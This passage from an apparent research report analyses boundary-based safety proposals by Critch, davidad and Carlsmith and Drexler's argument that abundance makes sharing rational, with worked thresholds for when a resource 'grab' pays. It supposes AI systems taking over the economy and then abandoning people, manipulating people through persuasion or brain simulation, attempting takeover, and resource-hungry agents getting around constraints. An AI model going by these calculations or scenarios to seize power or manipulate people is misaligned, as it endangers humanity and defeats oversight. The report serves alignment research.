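Exfiltration = *I*( *P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁ ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ )

This time the observer knows the environment and the boundary and wants to predict what happens outside. If knowing the person's thoughts would also help, the thoughts must be getting out by some route other than the person's actions, such as mind-reading. Low exfiltration is therefore a kind of privacy.

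In a toy example, the interior is one bit and the environment is another, and a new coin toss sets the environment bit at each step.

| How the interior bit gets its next value | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| It ignores the outside and follows its own coin toss | 0 bits |
| It copies the outside bit directly half the time and is otherwise random | about 0.19 bits |
| It always copies the outside bit directly | 1 bit |
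| It copies what the senses recorded one step earlier | 0 bits |

In the second row, the two bits match three quarters of the time, because they always match when the interior copies and match by chance in half of the other cases. An observer who knows the outside bit has −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the interior, which is 0.19 less than the full bit they would have without it.

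The fourth row matters later. Perception never counts as a leak by this measure, because the information that gets in comes through the senses, and an observer who already knows what the senses recorded learns nothing more from the environment.

The two measures can also differ. If the interior follows its own coin toss and the outside bit copies the interior directly, infiltration is zero and exfiltration is one bit.

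*«Boundaries», Part 3a* allows a whole history to be summarized in one number by taking the average over all the steps, a discounted average or the maximum. If a system suffers one complete breach of 1 bit in 1,000 steps, the maximum is 1 but the average is 0.001. The average is therefore a poor choice for preventing violations such as murder, where a single breach is serious.

### A system that keeps itself going

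A living system needs more than a boundary with low leakage. A rock also has a clear boundary, and *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* notes that it usually lasts much longer than an animal's. Critch therefore also requires that the interior and the boundary together make decisions that preserve the system, including its capacity to go on making such decisions. The definition is deliberately circular. Systems that work to preserve themselves tend to last longer than others, so there are more of them.

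Formally, a decision rule takes the current interior, actions and perceptions and gives probabilities for the next interior and actions. It doesn't take the environment as an input, so it can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. In the half-copying case above, the best rule can only give even odds, although the interior matches the outside bit 75% of the time. That rule's average error, measured by KL divergence, is 0.19 bits. This matches the earlier figure because the smallest possible average KL divergence always equals the infiltration.

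The rule doesn't have to be clever. Critch thinks many organisms satisfice rather than optimise. But for one rule to remain a good description of the system over time, the boundary has to stay mostly intact and the system has to avoid destroying itself. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* adds that the surroundings must be "sufficiently hospitable" for the system to continue.

An outsider can violate a system's boundary by bypassing its decisions and changing the interior directly, or by overriding its decisions by disabling or taking over the process that makes them. The definition needs the second kind of violation to cover even obvious cases, such as shooting someone. If the time steps are short enough, the bullet reaches the skin before it reaches the heart, so one could arguably class the wound as a perception rather than an infiltration. The shooting is still a violation because it ends the victim's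 decision-making.

### Crossing with permission

Living systems also open their boundaries to each other. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey, that do this to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision process running, and that process leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

The infiltration formula doesn't distinguish a crossing from a violation, since foreign DNA changes Bailey's interior either way. To tell them apart, we have to look at what caused the boundary to open. That may be a question about chemistry for paramecia, but for people it raises the familiar problems of consent, which someone can obtain by threats or lies, or from a child who doesn't understand the question.

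### Would very different agents agree on this?

Critch suspects that a rule protecting boundaries is less arbitrary than a purely human preference, which an AI system might or might not share. He conjectures that when living systems of almost any kind form colonies, they tend to develop standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries. He calls this speculation but thinks "there's a theorem here".

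Critch's reasoning borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on an obvious choice without discussing it, as when two strangers who have to meet in a city both go to the main station. The rule "don't influence my interior except through my perceptions" requires only the concepts of information and causation, which any scientifically capable agent would probably have, whereas a taste for chocolate means little to a creature without a tongue. Critch therefore expects agents from very different backgrounds to agree more easily on rules of this kind than on tastes. In *Acausal normalcy*, a 2023 post excerpted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he guesses that such values are "probably pretty normal" even among agents that can only reason about one another and never interact.

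The argument's weak point is the step from understanding a rule to following it. A burglar understands locks and still breaks in. "The strongest takes everything" is also easy to express in neutral terms, so simplicity alone can't favour boundaries. Critch also cites the Belmont Report, the American code of ethics for experiments on people, as a case of a powerful non-human institution (science) committing itself to respect autonomy. But humans wrote that code for other humans, and US law backs it.

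In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith defends a related ethic but says he isn't claiming that many kinds of agents would converge on it. He allows that norms like these have practical benefits, which help explain why humans came to value them. Those benefits often depend on the parties having roughly comparable power, so we can infer little from the history of human norms about what a much stronger agent would do.

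### Following a grasshopper

Several objections concern the mathematics. Scott Garrabrant, whose own theory of agents is closely related to Critch's, praised *«Boundaries», Part 3a* but doubted that every feature of a boundary belongs either to perception or to action. Some features seem to be controlled by both sides, or by neither. (The position of your hand during a handshake might be an example.) Critch proposed using the Shapley value, a formula for dividing credit among the contributors to a joint result, to decide which side controls each feature more. Garrabrant replied that this would produce a division, but not necessarily a natural one.

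Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on the theory of agents, makes a deeper argument about models whose variables are the physical states of small regions of space at particular times. In his example, a grasshopper is about to hop left or right, depending on what it sees. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables and the model includes both possible hops, so any blanket must enclose some empty air or leave out some of the grasshopper. Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because a blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. Such a blanket could fit a rock that stays put, but not an animal that reacts to its surroundings.

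Defenders reply that the variables don't have to be regions of space. The temperature of the grasshopper's skin is a legitimate variable wherever the skin is. Critch's definition appears to allow this, since it makes the boundary a function of the state of the whole world. So Eisenstat's argument defeats the simplest version of the idea, but not this more flexible one.

But this flexibility creates two problems. To define the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, you must already be able to find the grasshopper, which the blanket was partly meant to help you do. It also becomes harder to determine the causal directions, which Critch needs to separate perceptions from actions, because the new variables no longer come from the underlying causal model. As it stands, the definition seems better suited to describing systems that people can already identify than to discovering them in raw physics.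 *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* makes the related point that the definition doesn't specify where a boundary has to be.

### Which histories count?

Mutual information depends on how likely each history is. When the interior bit always copies the outside bit directly, infiltration is 1 bit per step if the outside bit is a fair coin toss, about 0.08 bits if it is 1 in 99% of cases, and zero if it is always 1. The interior is equally exposed in all three cases. A brain implant that issued the same command every second would therefore count as zero infiltration.

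A badly chosen set of histories can also make things look more robust than they are. In a simulated world containing only one moving pattern, almost any line around the pattern will seem to be a boundary, because nothing ever tests it.

One remedy is to ask what would happen under an intervention. If you change the outside bit from 1 to 0, the interior bit changes too, which reveals the connection even if the outside bit would never have changed by itself. This requires a causal model of the world and a decision about which interventions are realistic, since some interventions, such as dropping an animal into the sun, would destroy any animal's boundary. The remedy seems right, but it leaves some room for judgement in a definition that was meant to be objective.

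### Do boundaries come before cooperation?

A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* thought Critch had it backwards, because people create boundaries to help with coordination and only later come to value them for their own sake. The commenter compared this to finding cars so useful for getting around that one never gets out of them. The commenter added that too many boundaries make people lonely, and concluded that one should ask which boundaries would work well in a given situation rather than treat them as fixed and then look for ways to cooperate.

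The commenter raised some awkward cases. A baby starts life inside its mother and acquires boundaries over many years, and a dying person may lose them gradually. Two people locked in a tiny closet can't have personal space, but they still need a way to get along.

Another reader replied that personal space isn't a boundary in the technical sense, because people don't "set" or "establish" technical boundaries. This is reasonable for skin and cell membranes, but Critch's own list also includes fences and national borders, which people do establish. A comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* suggests accepting both kinds. Some boundaries have one obvious location, while property lines and the powers of a town depend on local law and custom. Developers could then build AI systems to respect the boundaries that the law already protects.

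Critch originally wanted boundaries to serve as the fallback in bargaining, but a boundary can't be the fallback for the bargain that creates it. Perhaps people's bodies serve as the fallback for a first agreement about, say, fences, and the fences then serve as the fallback for the next one. But boundaries that arise this way carry over whatever was unfair in the earlier agreements, so a party that lost its land a century ago might not accept today's fence as the fallback.

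### A minimal condition for safety

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has a narrower use for boundaries. He wants to get useful work from very capable AI systems without having to trust their motives. In his plan, the Open Agency Architecture, an isolated system proposes plans for limited tasks, and people carry out only the plans that pass a formal safety check against a detailed model of the world. The check requires someone to specify what counts as safe, and writing down all of human morality isn't feasible.

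His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that a much shorter specification will do. ("Deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions.) The version quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* claims that there is a set of features of possible futures, understandable to people, that can feasibly be kept at zero with technology that science can reach. It also claims that if all of these features are close to zero, humanity very probably survives.

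Boundary violations are his leading candidate for these features. He describes defending "the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as far less ambitious than teaching an AI human values. He also finds it more natural than corrigibility, which means an AI cooperates with attempts to correct it.

The condition would rule out plans that lead to violence or a pandemic, because in both cases something gets into people from outside. It wouldn't require anyone to cure cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's boundary and an AI that entered the body to treat it would itself cross that boundary. So the condition sets a minimum standard rather than a goal to maximise, and it would work even if the AI didn't care about people.

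A critic in the comments on the *compilation* argued that no finite list of prohibitions can guarantee humanity's survival. The critic's examples support only a weaker claim, that a rule against crossing boundaries isn't enough by itself. Davidad accepts the weaker claim in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, where he agrees that clean air, clean water and a small number of other things would need their own rules. He aims there to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, on disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, on excluding humans from cooperation. It is unclear how long the list must be to ensure survival, and whether people could still check a list of that length.

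### Neighbours who like paperclips

"Clippy" is an imaginary AI from discussions of AI risk that turns the whole universe into paperclips and kills everyone along the way. Carlsmith separates two fears about it. It might violate people's basic rights by killing them or taking their property, or it might gain control of the future and fill the galaxies with something worthless. Liberal societies have very firm norms against the first, but it is much less clear what those norms imply about the second.

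To show this, he imagines a society like ours with one additional group, the "humans-who-like-paperclips". They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they spend their spare money on paperclips, which they keep in neatly stacked boxes in their backyards. Other people may see no point in this, or in stamp collecting or noise music, but by ordinary liberal standards it is nobody else's business.

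Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs. Preferences about the spaces themselves, such as wanting trades to be voluntary and property to be safe from thieves, are not meddling. Someone who wants Jim to give up trashy television for Mozart has a meddling preference. So does almost anyone who ranks whole worlds from best to worst, because a world includes what everyone does in their own space. Seeking the best outcome is therefore hard to reconcile with respecting boundaries, since it gives an agent a reason to interfere in its neighbours' spaces whenever it is strong enough to improve them by its own standards.

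The example becomes harder if the paperclip-lovers come to own most of the economy through honest work and voluntary trade. Everyone else is richer as a result and keeps a large and secure backyard, but most of the reachable universe, some twenty billion galaxies, ends up as paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, though he compares it to losing a race for uninhabited land. He doesn't think that losing such a race justifies the kind of violence that people may use against an invader.

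In Carlsmith's story, the group keeps respecting everyone's boundaries once it is dominant, but only by assumption. The story therefore supports a conclusion about what would be wrong with such a future, but it isn't evidence that a dominant group would behave this well. It also depends on a theory of property, which Carlsmith admits is difficult. He asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether a government could tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor people who prefer staples. Davidad's condition raises fewer of these questions because it starts from the bodies of living beings.

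### Surgery and persuasion

Davidad uses surgery to show why protecting boundaries isn't enough. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin and removes part of what is inside, which could look much like a stabbing on the infiltration measure alone. Without an accepted procedure for opening a boundary, the patient couldn't stop an overzealous protector from blocking the operation. Davidad calls such procedures "boundary protocols" and credits the idea to Critch. According to *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he would prefer them to his own approach if they worked, but he can't see how to fill in the mathematics.

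The critic in the comments on the *compilation* also raised surgery, and a defender of boundaries replied that there is no conflict if the patient has consented. That settles the ordinary case, but the case is harder when a patient arrives unconscious and there is nobody to ask. Doctors then act on a guess about what the patient would want, and most people are glad they do. But a powerful AI system allowed to act on its guesses about consent could justify almost any intrusion.

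Persuasion presents the opposite problem, because it doesn't count as a crossing at all. Words reach people through their eyes and ears, so Critch's formula gives both an honest argument and a clever lie zero infiltration, as in the last row of the toy table. Critch clearly doesn't want to permit manipulation. In a passage on corrigibility quoted in the *compilation*, he writes that an AI should not mess with a person's perceptions, actions or thoughts in ways that reduce their ability to decide whether to correct it. This test is based on how the influence affects the person's decisions rather than the route it takes. It is a better test, but all persuasion affects decisions, and Critch doesn't specify in the passage how much is too much.

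Privacy may provide some protection. As the davidad dialogue points out, other people are sovereign from your point of view only as long as you don't know too much about their internal state. If you could simulate someone's brain from a detailed scan, you could try thousands of sentences on the simulation and then say the one that got the response you wanted. Low exfiltration would make this harder, but an AI system could still learn a great deal about people from what they say and do, since actions are a legitimate way for information to get out.

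Carlsmith's paperclip-lovers make only fully informed deals and influence public opinion by above-board means, so his version excludes lying. It still allows honest persuasion, so a group vastly better at persuading people could win every election without violating anyone's boundary.

### Pollution

A definition of a boundary violation should rule out poisoning the water supply but allow people to breathe out near each other, even though both put molecules into other people's bodies. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks what amounts of carbon dioxide or alcohol would count as a violation, and doubts that one simple principle could cover all toxins. Measuring mutual information doesn't solve the problem, because smoke at a constant concentration carries no information, while a harmless flicker of light may carry a lot. Somebody has to set limits for each substance,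 using medical evidence.

Limits for each polluter may not be enough either, since a thousand factories can make the air dangerous even if each stays under its limit. Davidad's separate rules for air and water are a sensible response because they apply to total pollution. They also slightly weaken the conclusion about cancer, since the framework could forbid smoke that causes tumours even though it wouldn't treat them.

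### Cruelty behind closed doors

Respecting boundaries can allow terrible things to happen inside them. Carlsmith says that nobody may torture a child at home, even in private, and that the same will apply to torturing digital minds once people can run them on personal computers. The usual justification for intervening is that the victim has a boundary too, as a child does inside the parents' house or a persecuted minority does inside a national border. Carlsmith would leave a planet of peaceful paperclip-makers mostly alone but thinks that preventing serious suffering can justify crossing a border.

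This requires deciding whose boundaries count, which Critch's definition can't settle. A bacterium satisfies the definition, so taking antibiotics would violate the boundaries of every bacterium they killed. Davidad restricts protection to "moral patients", beings that matter morally for their own sake, and mainly has humans in mind, with some weight for animals and plants. That is a moral judgement, and agents that agree on the mathematics could still disagree about it. For example, a digital mind would have no protection if it were in the computer of someone who didn't think it mattered.

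A theory of boundaries also needs a rule for when one violation is allowed in order to prevent another. The critic in the comments on the *compilation* gives the example of killing Hitler in 1940. The defender of boundaries wondered whether the theory should minimise the total number of violations, then noticed that this comes close to utilitarianism, since it would permit one murder to prevent two. Carlsmith relies on the ordinary morality of self-defence, which depends on who is attacking whom as well as on numbers. It allows you to kill five people who have broken into your house to murder you, if there is no other way to survive, but not to run over five bystanders because you need to get to a hospital.

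### Withdrawing support

The critic's most troubling example doesn't involve crossing a boundary. Suppose AI systems take over the whole economy, wait until people no longer know how to run it, and then stop maintaining the machines that keep everyone alive. Humanity would die out even though the systems never entered anyone's body or home.

The defender replied that breaking an agreement to support people is a form of theft, and therefore a violation. People plan around a promise, so withdrawing it takes something away from them. This argument applies only if there was a promise. People can also come to depend on a service that nobody promised to continue, and a careful AI system could avoid making promises.

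Another possible answer, suggested by Critch's requirement of hospitable surroundings, is to protect a system's niche along with its boundary. But a shop loses its niche when its customers go elsewhere, and few people would say the customers have wronged it. The rule would need to distinguish ordinary competition from abandonment, perhaps by requiring long notice or ensuring that people keep the means to survive alone. Carlsmith acknowledges the wider problem when he describes a future in which everyone who can feel anything is gradually outcompeted, loses their property and dies, without anyone breaking the law.

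Boundaries are also a less reliable fallback for bargaining when one agent depends on the other. In the earlier example, B had 40 units at home and a raid could cut them to 10. If B's home runs on electricity that only A supplies, A can cut B's fallback to zero by threatening to switch it off, without going near the house. Assuming A loses nothing by switching it off, Nash's rule gives A 70 units and B 30, so A does better than by threatening the raid.

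## Whether abundance makes sharing attractive to everyone

Boundaries protect what each party already has. Drexler's argument from abundance concerns what the parties could gain, and it appeals only to self-interest.

His argument is about states, companies and people who use AI, rather than AI systems with goals of their own. But it depends only on how the parties value resources and what they expect from a fight, so it should also apply to AI agents that meet its conditions.

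### From growth to fairness

Drexler's 2018 talk introduced the argument, and Drexler's 2024 article of the same title fills in several steps. Written out as premises, it looks like this:

1. Advanced AI could multiply the available resources about a thousandfold, within a period that today's decision-makers care about.
2. The more a party has, the less each additional unit is worth to it.
3. So most of the benefit comes from getting a substantial share of the growth, and going from half of the new total to 90% adds comparatively little.
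4. Trying to take 90% provokes conflict, which puts the gains at risk.
5. So each party should aim for a division that the others will regard as reasonably fair.

For premise 2, Drexler uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling has the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

The amount of growth also determines whether an uneven division leaves one party worse off. Suppose two parties start with half a unit each, and one ends up with 90% of the enlarged total. If the total has grown by half, the other party drops from 0.5 units to 0.15. If it has grown a thousandfold, the other party has 100 units, or 200 times what it started with. Once the total has grown more than fivefold, even a 90:10 division leaves both parties better off than when they started.

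Premise 1 is a big assumption. At the usual rate of about 3.5% a year, the world economy would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Drexler expects AI to speed this up by automating research and then production. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes a similar forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a civilisation of superhuman AI agents would probably have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Even if AI agents designed such technology quickly, building it could still take a long time. The newsletter calls for more thought about what it would take to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects most of a star's energy.

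Decision-makers must also believe in the growth before it arrives. In 2018, Drexler complained that none of the technologies he considered realistic seemed credible to policymakers.

### When a grab pays

Drexler plots these cases as curves and doesn't estimate how likely a grab must be to succeed before it is worth trying. The arithmetic below is this report's addition to his argument.

Agents A and B start with 0.5 units each, and the total then grows from 1 to *G*. If they share peacefully, each gets half of *G*. If A tries to grab more, it gets 90% of *G* if it succeeds and stays at 0.5 if it fails.

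With thousandfold growth, a peaceful share is 500 units, about 9.97 doublings from where A started. A successful grab yields 900 units, another 0.85 doublings. A would be risking 9.97 doublings to gain 0.85, so a grab makes sense only if its chance of success is above 9.97/10.81, or 92%. With growth of 50%, the peaceful share is 0.58 doublings and a successful grab still adds 0.85, so a 41% chance is enough.

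An agent whose value is logarithmic in resources does better in expectation by grabbing than by sharing when its chance of success is above ln *G* / ln(1.8*G*). If its value is linear, the threshold is (0.5*G* − 0.5) / (0.9*G* − 0.5).

| Size of the new total | Threshold with logarithmic value | Threshold with linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.035 (an ordinary year's growth) | 6% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 29% |
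| 10 | 80% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 56% |

In every row of the logarithmic column, a successful grab gains the same 0.85 doublings. Abundance raises the threshold because a failed grab loses more. With linear value, the gain grows along with the loss, so the threshold levels off at five ninths, or about 56%.

The model leaves out the destruction that wars cause, so the low thresholds in the top row don't mean that states should go to war whenever growth is slow. Fear of destruction can by itself do much to deter a grab. If a failed grab leaves A with only 0.05 units, the logarithmic threshold is already 82% when the total grows by half, and thousandfold growth raises it only to 94%.

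Doubts about the growth weaken the effect. If A gives thousandfold growth a 10% chance and otherwise expects 50% growth, its threshold is 64%.

Drexler's later posts add a reason for A to doubt its own chances. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) lists things a state can't know about a rival, such as what it has secretly developed or stolen. It mentions Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years. On this view, no state can justify much confidence in winning, let alone 92%. But leaders who overestimate their chances may go ahead anyway. Drexler also warns that a state which believes it is losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones, so a clear lead can endanger the state that holds it.

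### What a failed grab costs

The table assumes that a failed grabber gets none of the growth. Suppose instead that if A fails, it still gets 10% of the new total. Whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold, A then chooses between 50% of it and a gamble on 90% or 10%, so abundance doesn't change the threshold for either kind of agent. With logarithmic value, the threshold is always ln 5 / ln 9, or 73%, because differences in logarithmic value depend only on the ratios between outcomes. With linear value, it is always 50%.

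The argument tacitly assumes that a party that tries to take too much and fails will forfeit the gains. That would be true in a nuclear war, and Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible result of conflict. But a company that breaks an agreement and pays a fine might lose very little. West Germany and Japan became two of the world's richest economies within a few decades of defeat in the Second World War, though many of the leaders who had started the war were dead by then. An AI system that tried to take over and failed might be more like those leaders, since its operators could delete it.

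Abundance may even make the hidden premise less likely to hold, because the winners can show mercy while giving up little. If the total has grown a thousandfold, they can give a failed grabber 1% of it, which is 20 times its original holdings. But if an agent with logarithmic value counts on getting this 1%, its threshold falls from 92% to 87%.

The argument doesn't need the hidden premise if value levels off faster than a logarithm does. Suppose an agent values *x* units at 1 − *e*^(−*x*), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. If a failed grab yields 10% of the total, this agent's threshold is 65% when the total grows by half, 98% when it grows tenfold and almost 100% when it grows a thousandfold. Going from 500 units to 900 is worth far less to this agent than going from 100 to 500.

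Both steps are tiny, though. An agent like this is almost perfectly content with 100 units, so it has almost no material reason to grab more or to fear failure. Some other motive could easily decide what it does. Drexler's 2024 article grants that religion, ethnicity and grievance now drive conflicts in their own right, even if competition for land and resources lies underneath.

Abundance also affects whether a party resists an unfair demand. Suppose that A demands 90% of a thousandfold total, and B can either accept 100 units or fight for an equal share and risk being left with 0.5. If B values resources logarithmically, it should fight only if it has more than a 77% chance of winning. If the total had grown by just half, giving in would leave B with 0.15 units, so B would do better to fight even if it lost. Premise 4 depends on other parties resisting a grab, but great abundance gives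 them a reason to accept one, which makes peace more likely but not necessarily fair.

### How the extra share looks from here

In a footnote to the 2024 article, Drexler points out a problem with his own model. For someone who gets $100,000 a year, a logarithmic scale treats the difference between staying at $100,000 and moving up to $200,000 as equal to the difference between getting $100 million and $200 million. He thinks most people would care much more about the first difference. He doesn't cite a survey, but this seems true.

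If he is right, the logarithmic model overstates the temptation to grab. The difference between 500 and 900 units may seem trivial to an agent today, because both are beyond anything it has experienced. An agent that judges outcomes this way behaves more like the one whose value levels off, so the argument may work even if a failed grab forfeits only part of the gains.

The same observation makes the argument more fragile, because the agent's baseline will change. Once it is used to having 500 units, 900 may look like nearly double its income, much as $200,000 looks to someone earning $100,000. A division that seemed generous in advance could later seem stingy, even if everyone kept their promises.

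### Agents that always want more

Abundance doesn't make sharing more attractive to an agent with linear value, because it values the 900th unit as much as the first. If it has a 60% chance of success, it should attempt the grab at every size in the table.

Drexler replies to this kind of objection in the 2024 article by noting that some desires can be satisfied completely and that many people can use the same information without using it up. Both facts make ordinary human wants easier to meet, but they don't help with an agent that wants as much matter and energy as possible.

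His other reply is that AI systems needn't be like that. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that animals want to survive and acquire resources because evolution eliminated the ones that didn't. AI developers instead select for performance on tasks, much as farmers bred cattle for milk and docility. The systems can imitate people who pursue power, since their training data includes many descriptions of such people, but he regards this as a context-dependent pattern that developers can change. He prefers to organise AI systems like a large project, in which some systems propose plans, humans choose among the plans, and other systems carry out tasks with limited budgets.

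This claim is about which agents will exist, and it leaves open how a resource-hungry one would behave. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later summary of his position, accepts that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would tend to acquire resources and might get around constraints. A footnote to *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* lists ways such goals could still arise, including reinforcement learning, imitation of humans, and economic pressure on companies and their AI systems. Drexler's design may be better, but the problem could return if even a few developers choose differently.

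Abundance may not leave each agent with more if agents can copy themselves. If total resources and the number of agents both grow a thousandfold, the average share stays the same. Agents that use every spare resource to make more agents would also come to outnumber those content with their share.

There is little evidence on how current AI models value resources. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing. They estimated the fixed number each model found as good as the toss. For OpenAI's full-size models, this number rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.49 with GPT-5.6, close to the toss's average of 10. Newer models generally moved in this direction, although Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and Opus 5.5 more cautious still.

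A model that maximises its expected number of tokens acts as if their value were linear. But Mikaelson and colleagues didn't separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on extra tokens, and they caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what an agent does in practice. The stakes in this test were also tiny. A person with $1,000 and logarithmic values would price a 50% chance of winning $20 at about $9.95, just under its expected value of $10, so an almost risk-neutral answer to a small bet is very weak evidence of how an agent would treat a chance at most of the world's resources.

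Developers could also try to make AI agents value additional resources less as they gain more. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proposal by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill to make AI agents risk-averse about resources. If such an agent turned out to have goals that conflicted with ours, people could afford to pay it to cooperate. An agent that valued each additional unit of resources equally would demand too much, because a successful rebellion might bring it almost everything.

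The researchers aimed for a utility of −*e*^(−0.01*x*) for *x* dollars, which has a ceiling like the one in the earlier example. An agent with this utility values a coin toss for $100 or nothing about as much as a guaranteed $38. They wrote descriptions of such an agent and trained two Gemma models and two Qwen models to behave as if they had been given the description. The Gemma models learned to do this almost as well as models that were actually given it. The Qwen models improved much less on the main measure.

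The preference carried over strongly to choices about computing time in the Gemma models, and more weakly to choices about saving lives. However, the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question testing whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. The main tests use hypothetical choices, so they can't establish that a trained agent would turn down a real opportunity to seize resources.

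Two parties don't need the same kind of values to reach a deal. If A's value rises linearly with resources and B's rises logarithmically, they could split a total that has grown a thousandfold 900 to 100. B would still be 7.6 doublings ahead of where it started, and A would need at least a 90% chance of taking everything for a fight to make sense. A deal is hardest between two linear agents, because each values every unit it gives up as much as any other.

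### Rank

Some goods, which economists call positional goods, are valuable because of how people compare with one another. Only one person can be the richest in town, even if everyone becomes richer.

In the 2018 talk, Drexler suggests that enough productive capacity could end poverty without changing anyone's relative position. Billionaires would remain the richest and build starships, while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. The 2024 article claims only that abundance can reduce the problem to some degree.

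That would suit people who want to keep their rank, but not people who want to move up. Two rivals who both insist on being first can't both succeed, however much they own. A footnote to the article mentions attention and market share as possible resources, but neither fits the argument well. Market shares, for example, always add up to 100%, so one rival can gain share only if another loses it.

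Abundance may not deter an agent that cares only about how much it has relative to others. Suppose agent A holds half of the total and cares only about its share, and a failed attempt to take more would destroy the growth for both sides. A would still have half after failing, so it would lose nothing it cares about. It should therefore try even if its chance of success is 1%.

Most people care about both comfort and status. Suppose A counts each doubling of its resources as 1 point, and a rise in its share from 0% to 100% as 10 points. A successful grab that raises its share from 50% to 90% then earns it 4 extra points. If a failed grab again wrecks thousandfold growth for both sides, the chance of success A needs for a grab to be worthwhile falls from 92% to 67%, so abundance still restrains A, but much less.

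### Power over others

The wish to control other people is harder to accommodate than the wish to outrank them. Someone who wants to outrank others can be content to own the biggest starship and leave everyone else alone, but someone who wants to rule needs other people to obey. If the least those people will accept includes their freedom, no division of resources will satisfy both sides.

Drexler admits in the 2024 article that this desire "remains problematic". In the 2018 talk, he says that preserving people's relative status while reducing oppression is harder than ending poverty. He says that stable arrangements of this kind are possible but doesn't describe one in detail. According to a summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also leaves open how economic concentration will develop. This is a significant gap because concentrated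 wealth is a common way to gain power over other people.

The same weakness appears in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), where Drexler assigns a value of 95 to cooperation between great powers and 100 to total victory. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the small gap is based on material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil. A government that valued such things would prefer a certain victory by more than 5 points.

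### What a rich neighbour could do

Parties may also want a larger share out of fear. Drexler observed in 2018 that we object to other people having great resources and security partly because they tend to use them at our expense.

Suppose A accepts its 500 units but thinks there is a 10% chance that B will later use its own 500 to attack, knocking A back to 0.5. For an agent with logarithmic value, this makes the peaceful option worth 10% less. If a successful grab would remove the danger, the chance of success A needs to justify one falls from 92% to 83%. If A puts the risk of attack at 50%, it falls to 46%. B can reason the same way, so each agent may decide to strike first even if neither is greedy.

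*Coercive Cooperation* contains a payoff table that illustrates the problem:

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95 for each | −100 for A, 100 for B |
| **A seeks domination** | 100 for A, −100 for B | 100 or −100 for each, with great uncertainty |

Drexler writes that states with mutual confidence would make the informed, rational choice and cooperate. But if we take his numbers literally, each side does better by seeking domination, whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A gets −100 by cooperating and an average of 0 by fighting back at even odds. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

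Drexler argues that AI could change the situation by helping to build defences that keep each side safe even if the other is much richer. An attempt to dominate a cooperative but well-defended rival could then fail. If failure is as bad as defeat, with a payoff of −100, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 97.5%. The case for sharing then depends mostly on whether such defences can work, and less on abundance.

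His own claims have become more modest. In 2018 he expected that abundance would make policies leading to a fight over resources in the South China Sea look absurd. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says that the prospect of abundance can't eliminate competition, though it can make parties less willing to gamble their existence on winning. It adds that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security".

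### Growth in small steps

Thousandfold growth may arrive in smaller steps, such as seventeen successive increases of 50%. If A considers each increase separately, and loses only that increase if a grab fails, the logarithmic threshold stays at 41% no matter how rich the two agents have become.

An agent that plans ahead can avoid this trap if it expects a failed grab to shut it out of all later growth. Its threshold is 92% at the start, when it has a thousandfold increase to lose, but falls as the growth comes in and there is less left to lose. The threshold is 80% when a tenfold increase remains and 41% when a 50% increase remains. The prospect of abundance therefore restrains A most at the start and least near the end, when both agents have far more to fight with.

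Drexler acknowledges this condition in the footnote about the $100,000 income, where he adds that decision-makers must in effect face a single choice about a very large expansion, because a series of small decisions isn't equivalent. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also lists a single large move as a condition, alongside logarithmic value and greatly expanded gains. Yet *Coercive Cooperation* says that realistic paths from an arms race to mutual security must be incremental, even if AI shortens the time between steps.

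The two positions are compatible if the parties agree on how to divide the growth before most of it arrives and then carry out the agreement in stages. The 2018 talk makes a similar proposal, in which researchers and unofficial diplomats would draft agreements in advance so that governments have them ready when events discredit their existing policies. Such a shock could make the choice feel like one large decision, but the governments would still have to keep to their agreement through every later stage.

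## When a much stronger agent would still choose to share

The prospect of growth restrains an agent that fears losing a fight. An agent that is nearly certain to win has much less to fear, so its weaker neighbours need to know how much it would still leave them. This section first assumes that the gap in strength is large and constant. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states.

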